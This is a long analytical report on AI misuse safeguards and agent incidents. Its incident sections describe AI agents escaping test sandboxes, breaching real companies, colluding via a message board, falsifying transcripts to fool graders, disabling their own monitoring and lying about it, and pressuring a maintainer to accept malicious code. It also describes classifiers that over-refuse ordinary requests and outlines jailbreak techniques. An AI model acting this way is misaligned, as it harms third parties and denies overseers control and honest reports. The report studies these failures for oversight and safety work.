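Sharma and colleagues invited 405 people to attack a prototype, and about 183 actively took part. They offered up to $15,000 for a single jailbreak that could get answers to ten questions about chemical, biological, radiological or nuclear weapons. An answer counted if it had at least half the detail that a model without safeguards would give. The attackers spent an estimated 4,720 hours (90% interval 3,242 to 7,417) and sent in 113 reports. None of the reports contained answers to all ten questions, and nine contained answers to more than six.

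Many of the highest-scoring attacks exploited the grading, for example with very long answers that gained points through volume. One report seemed to succeed completely, but the classifier had correctly flagged the answer, and a fault elsewhere in the system then let through up to 128 more tokens. Testing the classifier by itself would not have revealed this fault.

The researchers also replayed a sample of the attacks against different combinations of defences. The attacks succeeded about 16% of the time against a model with no refusal training and about 14% against one with it. Adding the classifier for requests cut this to 2%, and adding the one for answers cut it to 0.5%. As in OpenAI's CyberGym test, the model's own refusals did very little. (The rate was low even without any defences because attackers had often reworded the questions until they were no longer asking for much.)

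The prototype refused about 44% of ordinary traffic on Claude.ai, Anthropic's chatbot site, which made it impossible to sell. Sharma and colleagues then built a more practical version that covered chemical weapons, which refused an extra 0.38% of traffic and added 23.7% to the cost of running the model. In automated tests it blocked over 95% of jailbreak attempts, compared with 14% for the model alone. But the thousands of hours of human attacks were on the prototype, so the best evidence that the safeguard is robust and the best evidence that it is practical come from two different systems.

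A larger crowd did find universal jailbreaks. In a public challenge with eight questions about chemical weapons, 339 people got past the classifiers on the first question and four did so on all eight, according to Anthropic's *AI Safety Level 3 Deployment Safeguards Report* (2025). Those four each needed at least 33 hours, and 50 on average.

Sharma and colleagues argued that partial success helps an attacker little, because making a weapon takes many steps. Their best attacker got fully detailed answers to six of the ten questions. In the simplest version of their argument, an attacker with an independent 60% chance of a detailed answer at each of N steps gets all of them with probability 0.6^N, or about 0.6% for ten steps. This calculation has the same weakness as LeCun's arithmetic about LLMs, because an attacker can try again or look up the missing step somewhere else.

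### A cheaper successor

Attackers learned to scatter the pieces of a harmful request through harmless text, and to have the model answer in a code that looked innocent without the request. In response, *Constitutional Classifiers++* (Cunningham, Wei and colleagues, 2026) introduced a classifier that reads each answer together with the request. This made the safeguards more robust but increased the compute they needed by 50%.

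To reduce the computation needed, they put a much simpler check, called a linear probe, in front of the full classifier. A language model produces long lists of numbers internally as it writes, and the probe is a small formula that uses those numbers to estimate whether the exchange is harmful. It needs almost no extra computation because the model has already produced the numbers. The probe checks all traffic and passes about 5.5% of it to the full classifier, and the system then combines the two scores.

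| System | Computing cost (older system = 100) | Serious jailbreaks found per million attempts | Traffic refused |
| --- | --- | --- | --- |
| Older system, separate classifiers for requests and answers | 100 | 18.7 | 0.073% |
| One classifier that reads both together | 150 | 8.9 | 0.038% |
| Small classifier first, larger one if needed | 27.8 | 8.8 | 0.036% |
| Probe first, classifier if needed | 3.5 | 5.1 | 0.050% |

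A jailbreak counted as serious if it got the model to answer more than five of eight questions in at least half the detail an unprotected model would give. In 1,736 hours of attacks on the final system, no one found a jailbreak that got answers this detailed to all eight questions.

The fall in cost is large and hard to dispute, but the gain in robustness is less certain because the last row records only one serious jailbreak in about 198,000 attempts. At the older system's rate, attackers would have found 3.7 on average, and they would have found one or none about 12% of the time by chance. This calculation treats all attempts as independent and equally skilled, which they surely were not. Also, after bounty hunters had found no universal jailbreaks for the system in the third row, experts outside the bounty programme found some, using automated tools and a lot of effort.

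A refusal rate of 0.05% is one request in 2,000. Real attempts to build a weapon are presumably much rarer. If they made up one request in a million and the classifier caught every one, 499 of every 500 refusals would still be mistakes.

### Claude Opus 4 and the 153 novices

Anthropic first launched a model with this kind of protection, Claude Opus 4, in May 2025. Its classifiers at first covered only biological weapons. According to Anthropic's *Activating AI Safety Level 3 Protections* (2025), the company had not determined whether Opus 4 was dangerous enough to need them. It used them because it could no longer rule that out and wanted practice before it had a model that certainly needed them.

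Anthropic expected some jailbreaks to get through and added other ways to find them. Slower monitoring classifiers reviewed conversations afterwards, outside firms watched black markets for jailbreaks, and a bounty programme paid up to $26,000 per jailbreak. Customers with a legitimate need could apply for exemptions. The classifiers in the product were smaller than those in the public challenge and had to refuse fewer requests, so they may have been easier to break.

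Even so, Anthropic expected that a highly effective, publicly known universal jailbreak would be available on no more than one day in every five to ten. At the upper end, that is more than 70 days a year. The estimate depends on quick repairs, for which there is some evidence. In one test, Anthropic trained a classifier on variations of earlier jailbreaks, and the success rate of later jailbreaks fell from 11% to 0.53%. Making the new classifier took 30 to 40 minutes, though deploying it could take days.

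If nobody has built a biological weapon with the help of Opus 4, these safeguards may have had little to do with it. *Measuring Mid-2025 LLM-Assistance on Novice Performance in Biology* (Hong, Kleinman and colleagues, 2026) reports an experiment that comes close to showing what would have happened without them. In it, 153 people with almost no laboratory experience had eight weeks in a real laboratory to work alone on tasks that model how someone would make a virus from its genetic sequence. The tasks used a harmless virus of the kind found in gene therapies. All the participants had the internet, and a random half also had the leading models of the time, including Opus 4, with the safety classifiers switched off.

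Four of the 77 people with AI (5.2%) completed the three core tasks, as did five of the 76 without it (6.6%). The models wrote good instructions for growing cells but often got DNA sequences and reagents wrong. Both groups rated YouTube as more helpful than any single model.

The trial doesn't show that the models were useless, because so few people finished that it had only about a 36% chance of detecting a doubling of the odds of success. Hong and colleagues tracked 22 steps, and people with AI were ahead at 21 of them. When the researchers pooled all the tasks, they estimated that AI made success on a typical one about 1.4 times as likely, with a plausible range from 0.74 (a slight hindrance) to 2.62. They had also set up the laboratory and supplied the materials, which a real attacker would have to do alone.

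AI made a much bigger difference on biology tasks that need only a computer. In *LLM Novice Uplift on Dual-Use, In Silico Biology Tasks* (2026), access to models raised novices' accuracy from about 5% to over 17%. Together the two results suggest that the hard part for amateurs in 2025 was laboratory work, which the models helped with least. The last factor in the formula was therefore small whether or not the classifiers worked, so a year without a biological attack by an amateur is almost no evidence that they did. It is also weak evidence about experts, because neither experiment measured how much a model would help someone who already had the skills.

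### Holding back Claude Mythos Preview

There was no such doubt about the ability of Claude Mythos Preview. Anthropic announced it on 7 April 2026 but did not release it to the public, because it was too good at finding and exploiting flaws in software. Willison (2026) noted in *Anthropic's Project Glasswing—restricting Claude Mythos to security researchers—sounds necessary to me* that it had already found thousands of serious flaws, including some in every major operating system and web browser. Anthropic gave access only to selected organisations, under a programme called Project Glasswing, so that they could repair important software first. According to *Claude Mythos Preview Raises Security Worries*, this was the first time Anthropic had published a system card for a model it was not selling.

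Restricting access is a crude safeguard, but it doesn't require anyone to guess a user's intentions from a prompt, and a jailbreak is useless to a criminal who can't reach the model. The restriction can still fail if the company chooses the wrong partners, a partner's security is breached, or the company loses control of the model's weights. Like other safeguards on closed models, it protects only temporarily. It also denies the model to everyone outside the programme, including a small hospital that wants to check its own software.

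### Claude Fable 5 and the weaker model behind it

Two months later, Anthropic put the same class of model on general sale. *Anthropic releases its first Mythos-class model to the public* (Nolan, 2026) reported the launch of Claude Fable 5 on 9 June. Fable 5 has the same weights as Claude Mythos 5, which only trusted partners can use, but the two products differ in their safeguards.

When Fable 5's classifiers detect a request about hacking, biology or chemistry, a weaker model (Claude Opus 4.8 at launch) answers it instead, and the user gets a notice. A mistaken block then gives the user a somewhat worse answer instead of none, so Anthropic could block much more. According to Anthropic, over 95% of sessions involved no switch. Up to one session in 20 therefore did, compared with one request in 2,000 for the earlier weapons classifiers. However, a session can contain many requests, and the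 new classifiers cover far more subjects.

By this point the model, without safeguards, could probably give significant help to well-resourced groups seeking chemical or biological weapons. Anthropic's *System Card* (2026) for the two models judges that it could, based on the developer's own assessments. Nobody has published a laboratory trial like Hong and colleagues' with a model this strong.

The safeguards also held up fairly well under attack. SC Media reported that an automated attacker, which could rewind the conversation whenever the system blocked it, succeeded 5.4% of the time on simple hacking tasks, compared with 56.6% for Opus 4.8. Bounty hunters made about 100,000 attempts and found two jailbreaks, each of which worked on only one task. AISI made progress towards a universal jailbreak in a short test.

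It is harder to know how many criminals have tried. Anthropic began keeping all traffic on its strongest models for 30 days, partly to find attacks spread over many requests. With a later update, Fable 5.1, eligible business customers can opt out of retention under Anthropic's *Made with Fable 5.1* until a new system is ready that keeps the data in the customer's own cloud storage. Customers have good reasons to want privacy, but nobody can search for attacks in data that wasn't kept.

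One of the launch safeguards was invisible to users. Fortune (2026) reported that if a user asked for help building frontier AI models, Fable 5 would give a deliberately weakened answer without telling them. Researchers and developers objected strongly, and within two days Anthropic replaced this safeguard with the same visible switch to a weaker model. A hidden safeguard misleads customers and makes outside testing much harder, because a tester can't tell a weakened answer from the best the model can do.

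### The US restrictions on Fable 5

On 12 June, three days after the launch, the US government put export controls on Fable 5 and Mythos 5, which barred foreign nationals from using them. It did so because researchers at Amazon had reported getting Fable 5 to identify several software vulnerabilities and to write code showing how to exploit one of them. Anthropic could not check nationality in real time, so it suspended both models for everyone. The government lifted the controls on 30 June, and Fable 5 came back the next day.

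The Amazon researchers had bypassed a safeguard, but they may not have reached a dangerous ability. Anthropic's *Redeploying Fable 5* (2026) reports that several weaker models found the same vulnerabilities, and that every model the company tried could write the same exploit, including the small Claude Haiku 4.5 and the Chinese model Kimi K2.7. Anthropic had an obvious interest in that result, but it also reports some outside support from testers at the Center for AI Standards and Innovation, part of the US Commerce Department, who found both the old and the new safeguards extraordinarily strong.

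The episode shows that a government can get a leading model off the market within days. That would not work for an open-weight model, and it was a blunt way to deal with one narrow jailbreak. Anyone who shares Sutton's suspicion of central authorities could cite the episode. Anthropic afterwards proposed a severity scale for jailbreaks, and the first of its four criteria is how far a jailbreak takes the user beyond what other tools already offer. By Anthropic's account, the Amazon technique would have scored close to zero.

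The repair made Fable 5 less useful to ordinary users. The new classifier blocks the reported technique in over 99% of cases, but it also rejects harmless programming requests more often, according to The Decoder's *Anthropic's Fable 5 is back worldwide after a two-week government ban*. The restrictions were more severe in biology, where Anthropic had launched Fable 5 with almost all questions blocked, including people's questions about their own lab results. In August the company rewrote the constitution and retrained the classifier, which cut the number of biology requests switched to a weaker model by about 85%, according to Anthropic's *Improving Fable 5's biology safeguards* (2026). Requests in virology, toxicology and molecular design were still switched, so Fable 5 remained of little use to professional biologists.

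With Fable 5.1, the number of wrongly blocked cybersecurity requests then fell by 60%, partly because Anthropic now allows the model to look for vulnerabilities, though not to write exploits for them. Finding vulnerabilities was most of what the Amazon researchers had got Fable 5 to do in June. A false-alarm rate can fall because a classifier has become more accurate or because the company has decided to prohibit less, and both contributed here.

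### When misuse got through

Other safeguards failed in public, for different reasons. Sometimes an attacker beat a working safeguard, which is a technical failure. Sometimes the developer chose to leave the safeguard out or weaken it. Sometimes the developer was able to stop the misuse but noticed it late.

All three played a part in the espionage campaign that Anthropic described in *Disrupting the first reported AI-orchestrated cyber espionage campaign* (2025). A group that Anthropic believes was sponsored by the Chinese state used Claude Code, Anthropic's coding agent, against about 30 organisations and broke into a few of them. Claude did 80 to 90% of the work. The operators split the attack into small tasks that looked innocent, and told Claude that it was helping a security company with defensive tests.

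The trained refusals failed, which was clearly a technical failure. Anthropic noticed the campaign in September 2025, after some of the break-ins had happened, and took about ten days to work out its extent and ban the accounts. Choice also played a part, since Anthropic had a technique for blocking requests but had not yet applied it to hacking. The blocking classifiers it launched in May covered only biological weapons, and by Anthropic's own account Claude Opus 4.6, released about three months after the espionage report, still had no safeguards that block cyber requests. Claude's limited ability also protected some of the targets, because it sometimes invented login details or presented public information as secret.

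It took no clever attack for Grok, the chatbot of Elon Musk's company xAI, to post antisemitic remarks and praise for Hitler on the social network X in July 2025. xAI blamed a change to the system around the model, live for about 16 hours, that added instructions not to worry about offending people and to match the tone of the posts it was answering. The company said it had not intended the result, but it had loosened the limits on a product that publishes to millions of people, evidently without testing the change well enough. This case therefore belongs mainly under developer's choice.

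The second Grok failure did far more harm. Around the start of January 2026, users found they could post a photo of a real woman or child and have Grok edit it to remove her clothes. The Center for Countering Digital Hate, a campaign group, estimated from a sample that Grok had made about 3 million sexualised images in 11 days, some 23,000 of which appeared to show children. xAI first limited image generation on X to paying subscribers. It announced measures to stop such edits for all users only after Indonesia and Malaysia had blocked Grok and regulators elsewhere had opened investigations.

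xAI announced those measures within weeks, so the obstacle was probably not technical. This was a developer's choice as well, and it caused more direct harm to people than anything else described here, even though the ability involved is far from the most dangerous. The episode fits badly with the idea that harm simply grows with capability, and better with Narayanan and Kapoor's view that outside institutions have to supply some of the control, although in this case they did so after the images had spread.

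The influence campaigns that OpenAI reported in October 2026 are the clearest case of late detection. According to The Record's *OpenAI says it disrupted Russian and Iranian influence ops that used ChatGPT* (2026), the Russian operators ran a fake research centre in Latin America and used ChatGPT to forge supposedly leaked documents. Some of their stories spread so widely that officials denied them. The Iranian operators invented seven journalists and placed nearly 100 articles under their names before OpenAI banned the accounts.

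A better classifier might not have helped much. A request to polish an opinion piece looks the same whether it comes from a student or a propagandist, so the evidence of misuse is in patterns across many accounts, which take time to appear. ChatGPT may not have mattered much to the campaigns either. Both also used older methods, and people can forge documents and write articles without AI. Banning the accounts removed a convenience, but the operators could replace it with an open-weight model.

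These cases are also a biased sample, because developers can report only the misuse they find. Biologists estimate the number of fish in a lake by tagging one catch, releasing it, and counting the tagged fish in the next catch. The same method could be used to estimate how much misuse goes undetected. If a developer found 20 campaigns on its service and outside investigators independently found 10, of which 5 were on the developer's list, the estimated total would be 20 × 10 / 5 = 40, including 15 that neither group found. The method assumes that each group is as likely to find one campaign as another. In practice both find the clumsy ones first, so the real number would probably be higher.

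## Reading incidents in which agents left their limits

In July 2026, three organisations found that agents they were testing had attacked real companies or real people, although nobody had asked for that. News reports of such incidents tend to lead with the number of agents or the name of the victim, which says little about whether control is feasible. The answers to five questions are more useful:

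- Which safeguards were on? A safeguard that was off can't have failed, though switching it off may have been a mistake.
- Which barrier failed? It could be a sandbox, a procedure for staff, or the model's own training to stay within its task.
- Who noticed? A developer that hears about a break-in from the victim has less control than one whose own monitoring raises the alarm.
- How long did it take? A slow alarm needs a different repair from a slow response to a fast alarm.
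- Out of how many runs? Three incidents in a hundred runs would be alarming, but three in a million might be a curiosity.

### How the Hugging Face breach unfolded

OpenAI measures how well its models can hack before it decides how to restrict them. In one of its tests, ExploitGym, an agent has to exploit a specified flaw in a program and retrieve a secret string called a flag. Each agent was meant to work alone, in a sandbox with no internet connection. But the agents could install software from a package store, a server inside OpenAI that fetched programs from the internet for them. Most of the agents in the breach ran on an unreleased research model that OpenAI had trained to be persistent and to work in teams, and a few ran on GPT-5.6 Sol. OpenAI had switched off the classifiers that block hacking in its products, because they would have blocked the test too.

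The dates below come from the technical report that OpenAI published on 26 August.

| Date (2026) | What the agents did | What OpenAI's staff noticed or did |
| --- | --- | --- |
| 12–13 May | Left notes for one another in the package store during training, which grew into a message board | Nothing recorded |
| 26 May | Reached the internet through the store | Around this time, an internal team saw an agent using the message board and some forbidden internet access |
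| 26 June | Gained administrator access to the store | Nothing recorded |
| 27 June | Probed the internal network | A monitoring tool raised an alert. Responders traced it to ExploitGym and the message board, but on-call staff advised that the run need not stop |
| 4–5 July | Overloaded the store until it went down | After a second alert, responders found the administrator-level break-in and took the store offline |
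| 6–7 July | Tried to reach the internet and failed | Rebuilt the store, closed the known route and resumed the tests |
| 8 July | Reached the internet by a new route and set up a new message board | Nothing recorded |
| 10 July | Found working Hugging Face credentials that users had exposed online | Nothing recorded |
| 11–13 July | Broke into Hugging Face's production systems | Nothing recorded |
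| 17 July | | Asked Hugging Face, which had announced a break-in the day before, whether OpenAI's data was affected |
| 19 July | Took administrator control of one of OpenAI's own research clusters | A third alert came at midday, and staff began stopping the tests about five and a half hours later |
| 20–21 July | | Connected the agents with the breach, told Hugging Face, then told the public |

At Hugging Face, the agents ran commands on 41 production servers, downloaded four private code repositories and collected credentials for the company's cloud and messaging systems. They went from a foothold on one server to administrator-level access on several clusters of machines in less than 13 hours.

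OpenAI's monitoring never detected the breach of Hugging Face. The alert on 19 July, eight days after the breach began, concerned activity on OpenAI's own network. Staff connected this activity to the breach only when they found Hugging Face credentials among the agents' files. By then Hugging Face had discovered the break-in on its own. OpenAI had contacted Hugging Face on 17 July, but only as a worried customer.

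Earlier on, though, the main problem was the response to signs that staff had already noticed. Staff saw the first signs about 46 days before the breach, and the alert of 27 June came 14 days before it. Responders identified the message board that day. But the leaders of the response on 5 July did not know about the board, or did not grasp what it meant, so they treated the outage as a security flaw in one server, repaired it and restarted the tests. Axios' *OpenAI saw warning signs weeks before Hugging Face breach* (2026) describes this as missing several warning signs and failing to act on them. OpenAI largely agrees, writing in *The Hugging Face incident and the road ahead* (2026) that some early signals "should have triggered an earlier response".

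The agents were trying to get a good score. OpenAI's models had never solved 198 of ExploitGym's 898 tasks, and some of those 198 are probably impossible. The unsolved tasks made up 93% of the tasks mentioned on the message board, so an unsolved task was about 47 times as likely to be mentioned as one they had solved. OpenAI later found that out-of-bounds probing had become more common during the research model's training, where probing sometimes earned a reward.

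Within hours of setting up the July message board, the agents had worked out how to produce the correct flags, which would have given them full marks. But some had read the paper that introduced ExploitGym and concluded that a grader would also check how they got the flags. The agents broke into another company because of this belief. OpenAI's version of the test had no such check, so the break-in was unnecessary.

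### What METR and Redwood Research could check

OpenAI let three researchers examine the records. Two were from METR, a nonprofit that evaluates AI agents, and one was from Redwood Research, which studies how to control untrusted models. According to METR's *Brief independent investigation of agents’ behavior, reasoning and collaboration* (2026), about 1,200 agents used the July message board and sent more than 70,000 messages and files. About 700 of them took part in the attack. Roughly 95% of the agents involved ran on the research model and the rest on GPT-5.6 Sol.

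Of the 533 agents that had been on the board for at least four hours before the attack, over 90% joined in, and many of them wrote in their reasoning that it was out of scope or unethical. A few refused. OpenAI describes one agent that paused because it had no permission to attack a real company, then carried on when another agent, with no more authority than the first, posted a go-ahead with a six-minute deadline. A model's reluctance is a weak safeguard if any other copy of the model can persuade it to continue.

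METR also found that in at least 96 of about 1,300 transcripts, or roughly 7%, the agent had falsified the record to show a command other than the one it ran. Every case METR found was a small, obvious test, and the agents' reasoning that METR saw was always about fooling the automated grader, never people. However, more successful falsifications would be harder to find, and METR could not rule out having missed some.

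OpenAI, by contrast, writes that none of the manipulation it observed affected the logs that its graders and monitors see. This is hard to reconcile with METR's finding of false outputs in transcripts that OpenAI supplied. OpenAI may mean that its logs accurately recorded an output that was false. A monitor reading such a log would still see the false output, although METR notes that an agent's transcript still showed the steps it took to set up the deception.

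The investigators had six days at OpenAI's offices, and OpenAI set the scope of their work. The scope covered 26 June to 13 July, which left out the events of May and the later break-in to OpenAI's own cluster. It also excluded whether the safeguards worked and how well OpenAI responded. The investigators could not run the research model. OpenAI could redact what they published, although METR writes that OpenAI redacted nothing important to their conclusions except where they noted it.

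Many transcripts also ran to millions of tokens, far too much for the investigators to read, so they gave most of the analysis to agents running on GPT-5.6 Sol, one of the two models that had taken part in the attack. These agents made errors that went unnoticed for some time, and they tended to adopt the point of view of the agent they were reading about.

The headline counts are probably still sound. METR traced a random sample of messages back to their senders and found that the agents in its data accounted for well over 95% of the activity on the board. Its account of the agents' motives is less certain. METR thinks they attacked Hugging Face mainly for clues about the grader, whereas OpenAI emphasises that they were looking for solutions to copy. METR took no payment for the work, but it accepted about $400,000 of computing credits, and it admits it kept in mind that a harsh report might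 discourage companies from inviting investigators again.

### Was the breach preventable?

OpenAI's defence is that its products have safeguards that these tests lacked. This is fair for the classifiers, because testers can't measure how well a model hacks while a classifier is blocking it. The breach is therefore no evidence about how well classifiers work when they are on.

OpenAI also claims that its models' tendency to compromise infrastructure during ExploitGym "can drop over 100x" under production conditions. Those conditions are the harness, which is the software that connects a model to its tools, and the standing instructions that OpenAI's products give the model. But "can drop" suggests the best result rather than a typical one. OpenAI calls the experiments preliminary and gives no baseline rate or number of runs. It attributes the effect to ChatGPT's harness in one part of the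 technical report and to the harness of Codex, its coding product, in another.

Even if the figure is right, a hundredfold reduction might not have prevented the breach. OpenAI launched tens of thousands of agents, and what one of them discovered, the others could use. What matters then is the chance that at least one agent gets out. Suppose production conditions cut each agent's chance from 1% to 0.01%. With 20,000 agents acting independently, the chance that at least one gets out is

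1 − (1 − 0.0001)^20,000 ≈ 86%

With only a handful of agents, the attack would probably have been much smaller, because they might never have found one another. The calculation shows only that a rate per agent is a poor guide to how a swarm behaves.

OpenAI also claims that its current chain-of-thought monitoring would have alerted its security team more than a day before the agents breached Hugging Face. But OpenAI expanded this monitoring after the incident and used hindsight to make it better at spotting this kind of behaviour. A fairer test would use an incident that the developers had not seen. OpenAI also does not give a false alarm rate, which matters because staff will soon ignore a monitor that pages them constantly.

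METR checked none of these claims. The monitoring claim also assumes that people would have responded to the alert. They had an alert on 27 June, two weeks before the breach, and the run continued. OpenAI's new rule for the most severe alerts requires staff to pause the activity unless they can show within 30 minutes that the alert is false. This rule is probably a more important fix than the extra day of warning.

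OpenAI had less excuse for leaving off the monitoring than the classifiers. A monitor that only reads an agent's reasoning doesn't stop the agent from hacking its target, so OpenAI could have measured the model's full ability with the monitor running. It already used such monitors on many training runs and on most of its internal coding agents, but not on these tests.

The defence also concerns the wrong setting, because evidence that the products are better protected doesn't show that a developer can control a model in its own laboratory. OpenAI built the sandbox and the escalation process for tests like these, where the other safeguards are off, and both failed. Customers may well have been safer than Hugging Face was, but developers run their newest models internally before anyone else does, often with reduced safeguards.

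LeCun said the agents did exactly what people had asked, inside leaky sandboxes. He is right about the sandboxes. Many runs shared credentials for the package store, which had the internet connection that the agents were meant to lack. OpenAI paused part of its training and is now adding separate layers of isolation and narrower permissions. A competent security engineer would have recommended much of this added protection before the incidents.

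But the agents went to great lengths to get around their instructions to use only the specified flaw. They also found several previously unknown weaknesses, and they were back on the internet less than two days after OpenAI rebuilt the store. The rebuild therefore gives no support to optimists who expect escapes to become rarer with each fix. It was a patch on a weak design, though, so LeCun can still say that nobody has seen agents leave a sandbox with several independent layers.

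### One run in 12, or one in 23,500

OpenAI's disclosure prompted Anthropic to search the records of its own hacking tests, and a week later AISI found a problem in a test that was still running. Anthropic and AISI both published how many runs they had examined.

| | OpenAI's tests | Anthropic's tests | AISI's test |
| --- | --- | --- | --- |
| Safeguards off | Classifiers and reasoning monitors | Classifiers and misuse monitoring | Classifiers |
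| Barrier that failed | Sandbox and escalation process | Isolation from the internet, because of a misconfiguration | The agents' own restraint, as AISI had allowed internet access |
| Who noticed first | Hugging Face | Anthropic, in a review of old records | AISI's general security monitoring |
| Time from first act to discovery | About two days for Hugging Face, eight for OpenAI | Up to three months | Up to three days |
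| Out of how many | About 700 of tens of thousands of agents | 6 of 141,006 runs | 10 of 122 runs |

Anthropic's *Investigating three real-world incidents in our cybersecurity evaluations* (2026) describes three incidents, over six runs, in which Claude broke into the systems of three real organisations. Irregular, a contractor, ran the test environments. The prompt told Claude that it had no internet access, but it did have access because of a misunderstanding between Anthropic and Irregular. The two organisations that Anthropic managed to reach had not noticed the break-ins.

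The three models responded differently to signs that their targets were real. Claude Opus 4.7 recognised in all four of its runs that it had reached a real company, and continued. Claude Mythos 5 published malicious software on a public site, where 15 real systems downloaded and ran it within about an hour. It had written in its reasoning that this would be wrong on the real internet, but then persuaded itself that it was in a simulation. An unreleased research model stopped when it concluded that its target was real.

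Anthropic considers these incidents closer to an operational failure than to a failure of alignment. That seems right for a model that had good reason to think everything around it was fictional, but it is much less convincing for Opus 4.7, which continued after it knew otherwise. The operational failure was not Anthropic's alone, since OpenAI (2026) disclosed in August that one of its models had broken into a real website from the same contractor's test environment.

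In AISI's test, agents had to find their way through a simulated network and could use the real internet only to download tools. AISI's *Incident Report* lists 19 actions that went beyond these limits. In the worst sequence, an agent running on Mythos 5 tried to get malicious code into a public software project and invented several people to pressure the volunteer who maintained it. The volunteer refused. AISI shut everything down within about an hour of the first alert and found no evidence of real-world harm. It admits that the margin for avoiding harm was sometimes narrow and depended on people being careful.

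AISI had not told the agents to avoid using the internet in this way, and a faulty prompt led some of them to believe the task had no legitimate solution. But an agent also used the internet this way in some runs where it had everything it needed. The incident is therefore better evidence about alignment than about sandboxes, because AISI had relied largely on the models to behave properly towards strangers.

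AISI's rate of 10 in 122 (8.2%) and Anthropic's rate of 6 in 141,006 (0.004%) measure different things, so comparing them doesn't show which agents are more dangerous. AISI's rate is about 1,900 times as high, even though Mythos 5 accounted for most of the cases at AISI and one of the three at Anthropic.

Every agent in AISI's test had an open route to the internet. Anthropic's 141,006 runs are those in which Claude could have obtained access. The comparison between the two rates depends almost entirely on how many of those runs had a live connection, which nobody has published. If one in a thousand did, Anthropic's rate would be 6 of 141, or 4.3%, about half of AISI's. If all of them did, it would stay at 0.004%.

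The organisations also counted different events. Anthropic counted only break-ins to real organisations' systems, while AISI counted any action outside the scope of the test. In one of AISI's 19 events, an agent made a server reachable from the internet, but the server didn't work and, as far as anyone can tell, nobody contacted it. Under Anthropic's definition, AISI's total might be close to zero.

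The overall rate of 8.2% also hides differences between models. Mythos 5 went out of scope in 9 of its 43 runs at AISI (21%), GPT-5.6 Sol in 1 of 35 (3%), and the other five models in none of their 44 combined runs. With so few runs, the overall rate is compatible with a true rate of about 4% to 15%. That range assumes that the runs were independent, which they were not, because one agent left accounts and instructions online for others to reuse, and Sol used an access token that another developer's agent had left in public.

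OpenAI's case has the same problem on a larger scale. The 700 agents that joined the attack were 3.5% of the total if OpenAI launched 20,000, and less than 1% if it launched 90,000. But because they followed one another in using the same security hole, their actions are closer to one failure than to 700 independent ones.

### When more disclosure looks like more failure

Suppose a company has 40 incidents in a year, notices a quarter of them and publishes a fifth of those, so the public learns of two. The next year it has 20 incidents, notices three-quarters of them and publishes four-fifths of those, so the public learns of 12. The published total has risen sixfold even though the number of incidents has halved.

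METR's public list, *Documented AI Agent Incidents*, shows how incident totals depend on what companies disclose. It had 44 entries in June 2026, before anyone outside OpenAI knew about the events at the package store. METR found 18 of them in its own evaluations, and companies shared 2 anonymously. The other 24 came from public documents, with 21 from Anthropic's system cards and 3 from an OpenAI blog post. Counting those 24 by developer would make Claude look seven times as bad as OpenAI's models and make companies that publish nothing look free of incidents. METR warns that it can't rule out much more severe incidents that companies kept to themselves or never caught.

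OpenAI did withhold some incidents. In early September, Reuters reported that the company's agents had taken over a dormant German wiki in the spring. According to Engadget's *OpenAI responds after report exposed another incident*, the agents had made over 15,000 edits, and OpenAI had known for weeks. The company explained that the episode was similar to ones it had already disclosed. Within days, Fortune (2026) reported that the agents had reached 12 more websites. Tyler Johnston, founder of the watchdog group the Midas Project, told Fortune (2026) that the US transparency laws passed so far would not cover such events, so disclosure remains voluntary.

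OpenAI then set up a formal process for reporting misalignment and published six cases on 16 September. The company warned that these were neither a full account nor a measure of how often models misbehave, according to Global News' *OpenAI reports 6 more AI “misalignment” incidents after Hugging Face breach*. The cases included an agent that uploaded a user's file without permission and models that wrote instructions telling their successors to hide mistakes. By 16 October the total had reached 19, most of them from May or June, as Fortune reported in *OpenAI discloses four more rogue AI incidents* (2026).

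Neither the publication dates nor the incident dates of these cases reliably show when incidents were most common, because developers have had the least time to find and publish recent ones. Incidents appear to surge in the autumn when sorted by publication date, but to peak in early summer and then decline when sorted by the date they happened. Mediafax's *OpenAI dezvăluie șase noi incidente de siguranță AI* reports that one of the cases published in September happened on 18 July and was discovered on 9 August. Financial Express' *Self-generated prompts & deception* reports that OpenAI had known about another since 25 May, nearly four months before the public heard of it.

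A delay in reporting an incident can matter more than the number of incidents. In June an OpenAI agent broke into a data portal of Medicare, Australia's public health insurance scheme, and the Australian government did not hear about it until September. Information Age's *Australia plots AI crackdown after OpenAI's Medicare breach* (2026) reports that the prime minister called the direct effects minor but the incident "completely unacceptable". A list of incidents would show this as one entry of low severity, but it is more serious as evidence about control, because for about three months the people responsible for the portal could not investigate the breach or repair the portal.

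Some cases matter even when we can't calculate how often they occur, because they show that a behaviour is possible. In June METR reported that none of its 44 incidents involved an agent taking effective steps to disable a monitor. But on 20 October, four days after the count of 19, OpenAI described two recent cases in which agents had treated routine instructions as permission to weaken its safety monitoring. One of the agents then falsely denied it. ABC News' *OpenAI says its AI agents disabled their own monitoring* (2026) reports that OpenAI thought this could be harmless over-persistence but had no satisfying explanation. The two cases show that a developer can't assume the monitors it switches on will stay on, though they are too few to show whether such behaviour is becoming more common.

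To find a trend, a developer has to look for the same behaviour in the same kind of record across successive models. OpenAI has published at least one such comparison. Mediafax reports that instructions to hide mistakes or misbehaviour appeared in 2.15% of the summaries OpenAI monitored while training GPT-5.6 Sol and 0.27% of those from GPT-6 Astra, a fall of almost 90%. This is better evidence for the optimists than any number of months without incidents. However, Fortune reported that OpenAI also found Astra's written reasoning reveals substantially less about possible misbehaviour. If the same is true of its summaries, part of the fall may be misbehaviour that monitoring no longer detects.

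## Testing whether a model working against its developer would be caught

An incident becomes public only if somebody notices it, so a list of incidents cannot show how much monitoring misses. Control evaluations avoid this problem because the testers set up the situation and know what the overseers should notice.

Some tests measure whether a model could get past oversight if it tried. Testers tell the model to pursue a harmful goal on the side while it does an ordinary job, and count how often a monitor notices. In other tests, they give the model an ordinary job and a tempting opportunity to misbehave, and see whether it does so without being told to. In April 2026, AISI ran this second kind of test to see whether models would sabotage safety research.

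| | Does not try in tests | Tries in tests |
| --- | --- | --- |
| Could not get past oversight | The developer has two separate reasons for confidence | Alignment has failed, but the overseers would probably catch the model |
| Could get past oversight | Confidence depends on the model behaving in real use as it did in the tests | Neither reason is left |

If tests show that a model can't get past oversight, its aims matter much less. But the result covers only the model and overseers tested, so a developer has to repeat the test for every release. Good aims protect people even from a model that could evade every monitor. Most anaesthetists could probably kill a patient without getting caught, and hospitals rely on their not wanting to. But to be confident that a model has good aims, a developer has to know what it does when it thinks it won't be caught.

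### What recent models could do

Anthropic asked both questions about Claude Opus 4.6 in February 2026. The commentator Zvi Mowshowitz reviewed the results in *Claude Opus 4.6*. One test, SHADE-Arena, gave the model a harmful side task. When earlier Claude models could reason at length, they often gave themselves away by mentioning the side task in their reasoning. Opus 4.6 was much better at avoiding this, but it did worse than before in the test's other two conditions.

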